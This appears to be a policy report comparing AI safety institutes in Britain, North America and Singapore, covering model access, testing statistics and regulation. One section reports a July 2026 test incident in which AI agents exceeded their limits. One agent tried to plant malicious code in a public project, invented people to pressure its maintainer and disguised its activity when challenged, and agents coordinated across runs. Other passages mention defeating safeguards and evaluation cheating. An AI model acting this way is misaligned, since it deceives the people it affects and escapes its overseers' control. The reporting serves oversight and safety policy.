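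Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" in tests before release, citing DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. In that report, the department's top civil servant sums up the institute's year by counting models tested, technical staff and access agreements, but not fixes. The institute could publish how many of the weaknesses it reported in a year were fixed before release, how many were fixed afterwards and how many were never fixed, without helping attackers. It could combine the figures for all companies to avoid embarrassing any one of them.

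### Whether safeguards have grown stronger

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of tests, with mixed results for safeguards. The institute's experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but it was taking them longer. Between two models released six months apart, the time they needed to find a general method of defeating the safeguards against biological misuse rose roughly 40-fold, from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

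That is real progress in the safeguards themselves rather than in promises about them. But the comparison covers two models in one area, and the institute found large differences between models and between kinds of misuse. Seven hours is also a day's work for one skilled person, and someone who finds a general method can share it. If 1,000 people use a method that took seven hours to find, that is about 25 seconds of work per user.

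Two months later the institute announced an automated technique that produces such methods even against the best-defended systems. Because a computer can now do some of the searching, the number of hours experts need to find a method may be a poor guide to how safe a model is.

It is also hard to know how much credit the institute deserves. Developers test their own safeguards and hire other outsiders to test them, so they might have made many of the same improvements anyway. A comparison between companies that cooperated closely and companies that did not would help, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the institute presented its results in aggregate, so outsiders cannot make that comparison. The measurements also do not show how often real users get dangerous help from a released model, and only the companies have records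 of that.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 one of the institute's own tests got out of control. Its staff were comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which an AI agent must complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran seven models 122 times in total. They had given the agents internet access to let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

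Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

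Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

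The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people on the internet. Staff had no system for watching the test as it ran. General security monitoring caught the unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

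The institute also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Two of its own reports had given it some warning. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations. As recently as December 2025, the government had said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

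The AI Security Institute's first explanation was that the agent was trying to finish its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and it turned to deception while looking for a way to solve a hard problem. In October the institute published a second account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws wider lessons about how models behave and how people oversee them.

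Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Anthropic's reply that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which puts at least some of the blame on the model and not only on how the institute set up the test.

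The incident shows that a public tester also has obligations to people outside the test. The institute had the companies' consent to run their models without filters, but nobody had asked the maintainer. The institute has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Any laboratory that tests dangerous abilities needs these safeguards before it starts. India's cells would need them too, and a dozen universities would find them harder to maintain than one laboratory would.

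A public tester also has to report its own failures, and the institute did this well. It informed GitHub (which hosted the software project), contacted others affected, and published its findings within weeks. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. It named Mythos 5 as the model mainly responsible, even though it needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep testing Anthropic's models. This is some evidence that its dependence on access has not stopped it from reporting problems with companies' models, though outsiders cannot see the findings it decided not to publish.

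A permanent laboratory can also learn quickly from an accident. By 28 September the institute had built an evaluation in which models could attempt similar attacks in simulation. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Consent or compulsion

The weakness of relying on consent became obvious that same month, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. Neither the institute nor the companies had started the dispute, and the institute had no legal means of ending it. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs had already raised concerns in 2024 about reports that some developers had not provided the early access they had promised.

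The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the developers of the most powerful models. The party won the election but has not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for Parliament (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by October.

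After questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in October, a cross-party committee of MPs called for a much firmer approach. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, they identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Three of them bear directly on the institute's work:

- *Model access.* No law entitles the institute to examine a model before release.
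- *Independent verification.* Britain lacks a system for checking developers' claims about safety.
- *Power to stop.* Public authorities lack powers to restrict or halt the release of a dangerous model.

The others include mandatory incident reporting, controls on how companies use new models internally, and whistleblower protection. The committee also suggested giving developers a legal duty to prevent harm.

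The government earlier argued against new powers. When an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute, the technology minister Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, by regulators who know the field. This approach works well for the bank, whose regulator understands lending, but badly for a model that can attack computer networks, because the harm may fall on someone who never used it.

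A better argument for consent is that testers get more help from companies that cooperate willingly. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to force its engineers to explain how a filter works, prepare a version without it, and answer questions the same afternoon. If every finding could lead to a penalty, lawyers would read each message first. OpenAI and Anthropic made their fixes through quick exchanges between technical staff. The committee itself credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible and wants to protect that cooperation.

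Still, the committee points out that cooperation is least dependable when it matters most. If the institute concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees, the company can release it anyway. The successful fixes don't disprove this, because in those cases the company agreed that it had a problem.

A right of access might not have prevented the 17-day interruption, because the companies would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and the American one has far more power over them. Britain's main threat would be to keep an untested model off the British market, so a right of access would achieve little without the power to stop a release. Even a ban would mainly deprive British customers of the model. It would not prevent a company from using the model in California, or protect British hospitals from an attacker who used it abroad. The value of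 a right of access therefore depends partly on how much the companies value British customers, and on whether Britain acts alone or alongside others such as the European Union, which has given itself enforcement powers.

A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum, such as a few weeks' access before a British release and prompt reports of serious incidents, and leaving closer cooperation voluntary. Parliament could also give a separate regulator the power to stop a release, so that engineers could talk to the institute a little more freely. In British aviation, one body investigates accidents and another enforces the rules. This separation would be imperfect for AI, because the regulator would have to rely on the institute's findings.

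Ministers have moved closer to the committee's position. In September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to its chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he committed to none of them (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also gave the institute the job of publishing proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

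Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, welcomed the principles as close to the committee's own, then asked whether the companies would go along with them. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies and even some of them wanted intervention. But in the announcement, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation. The announcement includes no legal right of access and no power to stop a release. The government had not published a formal reply to the committee by early December.

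The offer looks modest beside the advice Burnham had just received. The institute's directors had written to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that the methods would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

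### Businesses that only use AI

A quarter of British businesses used AI in January 2026, up from a tenth two years earlier, according to DSIT. Very few of them will deal with the institute, but they may be held responsible for harm that originates with a developer. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are poorly placed to spot the risks. The committee also found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI.

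Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a market of British firms that test AI for others. Inspect could become the standard testing software, which would save new firms the cost of building their own. The institute could help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those that meet them. Government contracts would give certified firms steady work, and the certificate would help them win private customers. A bank could then pick a testing firm from a list instead of judging for itself which ones are competent.

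The certificate would cover the tester rather than the bank's assistant, and the bank could still ignore a bad result. The institute could also take on too much. Its hundred or so technical staff could not advise every business that uses a chatbot, and each specialist who writes procurement rules has less time to work on dangerous models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise this risk and advise the institute not to run AI projects for the public sector. Setting standards is a sensible compromise, because thousands of deployers can use one good test method.

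It would also make the institute less dependent on the developers. A bank can test the assistant it has bought without asking OpenAI to share an unreleased model, and a request from the White House would not interrupt the work. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit. The tasks ministers gave it in October and November 2026 mainly concern new models and international standards. For now, the bank can download Inspect for free but has to find its own testers.

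## The United States and Canada: a consortium and a research programme

If the invented bank were American, it would probably start with the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for measurement standards. NIST has since added a consortium of nearly 300 organisations and a small testing centre, CAISI. None of these can force a company to change an AI system.

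Canada gave most of its AI safety institute's work to two existing organisations. One funds university researchers and the other runs projects for the government. Of the arrangements already in operation, this is the closest to India's plan, although it differs in one important way.

### One limit, four functions

NIST divides the management of AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST intends the first to cover the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories, 72 of the latter in total. The bank could take its limit on Hindi errors through all four:

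- *Govern.* The board decides who has the power to hold back the Hindi version, and records this before there is a test result to argue about.
- *Map.* Staff work out who will use the assistant and what a wrong answer could cost them. They find that mistakes about loans are the expensive ones, and set the limit at 2 percentage points.
- *Measure.* Testers put questions to the assistant in both languages and report the difference with its margin of error. After release, they keep sampling real conversations.
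- *Manage.* The person named by the board acts on the result, for example by sending Hindi questions about loans to human staff until the developer has improved the model. Then the testers try again.

The bank needn't do these in order. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and the bank might well return to mapping after a bad test result.

The four functions cover every step from a principle to a measured result, but NIST leaves users to set the numerical limits. It was writing for hospitals and toy makers as well as banks, and no single limit would suit them all. A second bank could therefore set its limit at 10 points, document the decision and follow the framework just as well. If a bank follows the framework, its customers can infer something about its procedures, but not how well its AI system works in Hindi.

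### Who uses it, and whether it changes anything

The framework is voluntary and NIST does not certify users, so there is no reliable count of them. Some, including the software company Workday and the city of San José, have described how they used it. State law gives companies a reason to adopt it. In Texas, an AI law that took effect in January 2026 encourages companies to look for problems by protecting those that find their own violations through an internal review, provided that they substantially comply with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework.

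Good evidence that the framework changes AI systems is much harder to find. A company's own account of how it applied the four functions isn't enough. Finding that adopters have safer products wouldn't be enough either, because careful companies are the most likely to adopt a voluntary framework and might have had safer products anyway. A convincing study would follow similar companies before and after some of them adopted the framework, and measure something customers experience, such as the difference in error rates between Hindi and English.

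NIST's consortium began work on a voluntary reporting template that could have helped. The template was for reporting how organisations manage the risks of generative AI, and members presented findings about it at the consortium's first in-person meeting, in December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. If it asked companies what they had measured and what they then changed, a few hundred completed copies would reveal a lot, even though companies are reluctant to report failures.

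NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The original framework lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a characteristic of a trustworthy system. The bank could keep its Hindi limit whatever the new version contains, but an employee defending the limit to the board might have one less official document to cite.

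### What consortium members sign

NIST called for consortium members in November 2023, expecting them to bring expertise, models, data or products, along with infrastructure and space for meetings and visiting researchers. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* records more than 600 letters of interest by the extended deadline of 15 January 2024 and over 200 member organisations by 8 February. By December there were more than 290, including state and local governments, nonprofits, and big developers such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, MeriTalk reports.

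Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and results with an outside organisation. The laboratory cannot pay its partner under this contract, so members cover their own costs. Microsoft can easily spare an engineer for a year of meetings, but a charity that helps people dispute bank decisions probably can't, even though it may know more about what goes wrong for customers.

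NIST does little to correct for this when it selects members. It screens applicants and, under the rules announced in May 2026, accepts those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. This process would not prevent developers from outnumbering the people affected by their products.

The agreement also limits what members may say in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives the approved wording, in which a member states that it is collaborating with NIST and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products under the consortium. Members may not go beyond this wording, and they must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance.

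The first rule is sensible, since a company could otherwise present its membership as evidence of safety. The clearance rule is harder to defend, because a professor who thinks a task group has gone wrong would apparently have to ask NIST before writing about it.

### A long interruption

In 2024 the consortium worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and the safety and security of models. At the December meeting, members presented the reporting template, along with work on evaluating the risk that AI helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon and on the difficulty of protecting models from misuse. It is hard to tell how much these findings about methods shaped NIST's own publications, and even harder to trace them to a change in a product.

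NIST planned to take new members in 2025 but did not reopen applications until 29 May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. It expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, 20 months after the December 2024 meeting. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement first.

The new consortium has six task groups:

- one writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI that then go to private standards bodies
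- one develops tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in a NIST evaluation programme called ARIA
- one identifies gaps in the science of evaluation
- one works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks in large language models
- one writes templates for documenting data, models, systems and tests
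- one, restarted from the old consortium, covers chemical and biological security.

NIST chose the consortium's subjects itself rather than leaving the members to decide together, and it changed them after a change of government. No group is now devoted to synthetic content, while the consortium's goals have grown to include investing in AI-enabled science and promoting American AI. Politics doesn't explain every choice, though. The Action Plan called for removing misinformation from the framework, yet the group working with IARPA studies it, presumably because intelligence analysts need models that don't mislead them.

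Zero drafts are the most likely of these projects to affect products, because a company may have to meet a standard to win a contract. The companies whose systems a standard would measure can help write the first draft. Their engineers know which tests are practical, and they might actually run a test they helped design. But developers are unlikely to propose a test that their own products fail, which could weaken the standard.

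### What better measurement could save the bank

Work on measurement could cut the cost of the bank's test by more than half. NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 document on statistics, argues that people who evaluate language models should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results. This means stating what they assume about where the questions came from and what the score is supposed to represent.

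If the assistant gets the same 70 of its 1,000 Hindi questions wrong every time, its error rate on those questions is exactly 7%. As an estimate of its error rate on everything customers might ask, that 7% has a 95% interval of about 5.4% to 8.6%. A report that gives "7%" without explanation could mean either.

The choice of questions matters too. The bank's original test used separate questions in each language and needed about 4,000 per language to show that a 3-point difference exceeded the 2-point limit. Now suppose testers translate each English question into Hindi, so that the questions form pairs. Of 1,000 pairs, the assistant gets 35 wrong in both languages, 35 wrong only in Hindi and 5 wrong only in English. The error rates are still 7% and 4%, but the 35 questions that are hard in both languages no longer add noise to the comparison. The standard error of the difference is

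√((0.035 + 0.005 − 0.03²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0063,

compared with 0.0102 before. The interval is about 1.8 to 4.2 points, which still includes 2, so 1,000 pairs are not enough. About 1,500 would be. That saves 2,500 questions in each language, or 5,000 answers that somebody would have had to mark.

Translated questions, however, leave out whatever only Hindi speakers ask, and they may be more formal than what customers type. The bank could use pairs to check its limit and a smaller set of real Hindi questions to look for problems that the pairs miss. A consortium is well suited to developing this kind of advice, because thousands of deployers could use it but no single deployer has much reason to pay for it.

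### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. A few days earlier, Lutnick had said that companies would want somewhere to have a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

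In the autumn of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. The older name remains more familiar.

The testing continued through both changes. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI of America's adversaries, including possible hidden backdoors. Its mission, like the British institute's, does not cover unequal error rates in a bank's assistant.

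Two of its tasks are to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties may make it awkward for a testing body to announce that an American model is dangerous.

CAISI is also very small, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story on ABC News. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since, and others have also left.

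Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. More money would let CAISI run more tests, but outsiders would trust the results less if they suspected the White House had edited them.

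### What CAISI sees and what the public sees

CAISI has much better access to models than one would expect from its budget. The old institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join in, and some of the work can take place in classified settings, which a university could rarely offer.

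The agreements are voluntary, and NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements", like the fixes OpenAI and Anthropic made after British and American tests in 2025. As in Britain, the published count covers evaluations, not fixes.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The order called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so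 outsiders could not check whether companies were following it.

On 17 July, after the reported pause, NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model that had come out a month earlier. The Associated Press report that CAISI has stopped publishing its research is therefore slightly overstated. The pause may have covered only some models, or officials may have made an exception. Under its newest name, the centre has also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it.

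The GLM-5.2 assessment is an example of what the public loses when reports stop. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It compared models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of the tasks would solve about 91% with 400 more points. NIST (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its limits) better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run it on their own computers can still get around its safeguards.

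The British institute's own tests give some reason to trust these results despite the centre's promotional duties. They agree with CAISI's assessment that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

There are also legitimate reasons to keep some findings private. Details could help attackers, and a developer may be less willing to share an unreleased model if a public report will describe its flaws. Neither is a strong reason to withhold a summary once the model is on sale and the developer has had time to fix the worst problems. A deployer could use that summary to choose between two American models, a choice for which it now has to rely largely on what the developers publish about themselves.

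### Canada: money for existing institutions

Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute in April 2024 and launched it that November. At C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, its budget is not far below CAISI's. The Canadian AI Safety Institute divides its research into two streams:

- *Research led by academics.* CIFAR, a research charity that has coordinated Canada's national AI strategy since 2017, runs competitions for university researchers. It has about C$27 million for this.
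- *Projects directed by government.* The National Research Council, the federal government's main research organisation, works on questions that the government chooses, such as cyber security.

CIFAR announced its first ten "catalyst" projects in mid-2025. Each received about C$100,000 for one year, which pays for roughly one researcher. One team studied how to make AI-run chemistry laboratories safe, and another worked on detecting foreign disinformation campaigns. Later that year CIFAR added two larger networks, each funded for two years. The first is developing ways for courts to handle AI-generated evidence, and the second addresses AI systems that treat some dialects of English worse than others.

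The dialect network is closest to the bank's problem, and its design is better suited to changing a product than a one-year grant is. CIFAR intends these networks to develop solutions that people can use, whereas a catalyst project can succeed by producing a paper. Even so, a bank would have to adopt the result voluntarily. When the institute opened, no Canadian law on AI obliged anyone to act on its findings. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that might have created such an obligation, died in January 2025 when the prime minister prorogued Parliament.

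The institute has also taken part in the international joint tests, though Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in them. Funded projects, international cooperation and early research are a reasonable first-year return on a small budget, but the institute did not produce a publicly documented fix like the British ones.

Canada was not much quicker than India at awarding grants. It awarded its first ten about seven months after launching its institute and more than a year after the government promised the money. India picked its first eight projects about seven months after it approved the IndiaAI Mission. But Canada could open its institute without building a new organisation first, because CIFAR already had experience running grant competitions and the National Research Council already had laboratories and staff. India could use its research councils in a similar way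 while it works out its own institute's formal constitution.

The most distinctive part of India's plan is that it assigns work to partners' cells. Canada provides less evidence about this, because its government assigns work only to its own research organisation, the National Research Council, and lets academics propose their own projects. Jobs that no academic wants, such as maintaining a benchmark, are therefore either done by the Council or not done at all.

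South Korea combined a laboratory with a consortium. It opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a public electronics research organisation, with 24 companies, universities and research bodies as partners. The partners can share expertise and data without waiting for the institute to hire specialists, while the institute keeps its own staff for testing. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also gives the institute a legal basis, which the Canadian and American bodies lacked when they began.

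### Who decides, who pays and who has to act

The North American bodies differ most in who chooses the work, and least in what happens to the findings:

| | Sets the agenda | Pays | Sees the models | Must act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consortium | NIST, while members decide what to contribute | Members cover their own costs | Whoever a member chooses to show | Nobody |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department, with growing White House influence | Federal government | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement with developers | Nobody |
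| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Academics, within themes that CIFAR sets | Federal government | Researchers, who can always use public and open-weight models | Nobody |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the National Research Council | Federal government | Federal government | Government researchers, as far as developers agree | Nobody |

A developer may have good commercial reasons to fix a fault even if nobody orders it to, so the last column is less discouraging than it looks. But the incentive is strongest when customers know about the fault, and under most of these arrangements they learn little.

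One American agreement could change that for the federal government, a very large customer. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. A buyer can turn down a product that fails a test without a new law. If the GSA sets a limit before it sees the results, keeps to it and retests after updates, the findings would reach a buyer who can act on them and a developer who stands to lose a sale. A bank's needs differ from the government's, and a model that passes may still be poor at Hindi, but the bank could copy the method by writing its 2-point limit into the contract with its developer.

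## Singapore: matching companies that deploy AI with companies that test it

The invented bank would have to find its own testers in Britain, but in Singapore it could ask the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that introduces organisations using generative AI to firms that specialise in testing it. Between February 2025 and May 2026, 30 applications from 14 sectors went through this process, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. They include a hospital's tool for summarising reports, an airport chatbot and a bank's tool for writing emails. The British and American institutes mostly test the underlying models rather than applications like these.

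The companies keep almost all their test results private, though, so Singapore has produced much better evidence about how to test an AI application than about whether testing improves it.

### Who does what

Three organisations share the work:

- *The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)* regulates telecommunications and media, and writes the government's guidance on testing AI.
- *The AI Verify Foundation* is IMDA's subsidiary. It maintains free testing tools, runs the matching, and had 200 member organisations in mid-2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*
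- *The Digital Trust Centre*, at Nanyang Technological University, has served as Singapore's AI Safety Institute since May 2024. It does research and represents the country in international tests.

Singapore set up its AI safety institute quickly by giving an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, a second title. The centre had already been running for over a year on a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, according to its *About Us* page. The grant covers all of the centre's work on digital trust, so the institute's share is unclear.

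The matching grew out of a toolkit, also named AI Verify. IMDA developed it with companies such as Google, Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS, and released it for an international trial in May 2022. The toolkit combines technical tests of a model with process checks, which are questions about how the organisation manages the model. Singapore Airlines wanted to test a language model that found answers to staff questions about human resources, but the trial version did not support that type of model, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*. The airline instead used the process checks and the other parts of the toolkit that applied.

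### The 2025 pilot

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. Over the next few months, 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application worked with 16 testing firms. Some joined with a partner, and the foundation found partners for others. Two applications had two testers each, and one firm only gave advice.

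The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists the conditions the organisers set. The application had to use a large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It had to be in use or being prepared for use. The tester had to be someone other than its builder or deployer, and had to test the application itself rather than the paperwork or the underlying model.

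About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. They represented ten industries, such as banking, insurance, healthcare and manufacturing. Sixteen of the 17 applications already had users, though seven of those were in limited release. Twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public. In 12 of the 17 applications, the AI's output went through a person before it had any effect, so most of the applications gave someone a chance to catch mistakes.

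Each deployer chose which risks to test. Most worried about inaccurate or unreliable answers, and the next most common concerns were breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Only five of the 17 tests used standard benchmarks, because no benchmark covers a company's own documents. Testers instead wrote questions for the particular application, simulated unusual customers or attacked the system. To mark the results, 14 tests used an AI model and 13 used human reviewers, often to check the AI model's marking.

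Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 cases. Many of the pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks, but the range was wide:

| Application and tester | What the tester used | Effort | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital's report summaries, SoftServe | About 100 past reports | About 30 hours | Lessons about method, no scores |
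| Changi Airport's chatbot, PRISM Eval | About 27,000 hostile prompts | About 100 hours, plus a week of a developer's time | No scores |
| CheckMate's scam checker, Advai | 450 benchmark prompts, 386 written by experts and 380 by AI | 137 hours for the tester | "Resilient" to various attacks, no rates |
| Standard Chartered's email writer, PwC | Draft emails for invented clients | About 620 hours | No scores |

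Standard Chartered and PwC also spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews before they could start testing, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025). The computing cost only a few hundred dollars. Introducing a deployer to a tester saves the deployer a search, but most of the work comes afterwards.

Most tests used a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not to measure small differences or rare but serious failures. With 300 questions in each language, the invented bank's 3-point gap between Hindi and English would have a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the bank could not tell whether the assistant was worse in Hindi. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations has a 5% chance of giving none in a test of 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

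Rarer failures need far more tests than the report suggests. To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester would need about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, estimates about 10,000, but that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

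The AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot. Deployers should take time to decide which risks matter in their own case. They should expect to create test data rather than find it. They should test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They may have to use AI judges, since people cannot assess every output, but those judges must first be calibrated by humans. The foundation also found that organisations underestimate how much time they need from their own experts.

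### One pairing: a hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, built a tool that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory report on the tissue. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps, and follows American guidelines to recommend when the patient should come back. The tool runs a version of Anthropic's Claude on PAIR, a platform built by a Singapore government team.

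The hospital eventually wants to use the tool without a person checking every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source measure, but did not know whether the scores were reliable. Such measures can weight every statement equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

SoftServe, a consulting firm, replaced the single score with separate checks, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes. Hospital staff and medical experts first prepared the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports. The hospital then adjusted the tool's instructions so that it listed its eight facts in a fixed format, and SoftServe wrote ordinary computer scripts to answer four questions:

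- Do the tool's facts match the experts' facts?
- Does its recommendation match theirs?
- Are its facts consistent with one another? If it found no adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous), it should not report the size of the largest one.
- Does its recommendation follow from its own facts under the guidelines?

No AI judge was necessary, because a script can compare two numbers or apply a published rule.

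The scores are confidential, but the participants reported publicly that the tool sometimes got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation. Suppose a patient has six adenomas, the largest 12 millimetres across, and the tool records it as 8. The guidelines call for another colonoscopy in three years if there are five to ten adenomas, or if any adenoma measures 10 millimetres or more. The tool would still correctly recommend three years, because the patient has six adenomas. For a patient with a single 12-millimetre adenoma, the same mistake could delay the next examination by years. A test that checked only final recommendations would miss the error in the first case, and the tool could then make the same error in the second, where it could harm the patient.

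The participants also thought that extracting facts one at a time was significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, as the tool did. The one-at-a-time approach is worth trying, but the comparison was hardly fair because the facts extracted that way were the experts' reference answers.

They suggested that the tool show the sentence each fact came from, so that a doctor could check it quickly, and that it send uncertain cases to a person. There is no public record that the hospital made either change. PAIR did not support automatic checks of this kind, so the hospital would need to do considerable integration work or ask its staff to take extra steps.

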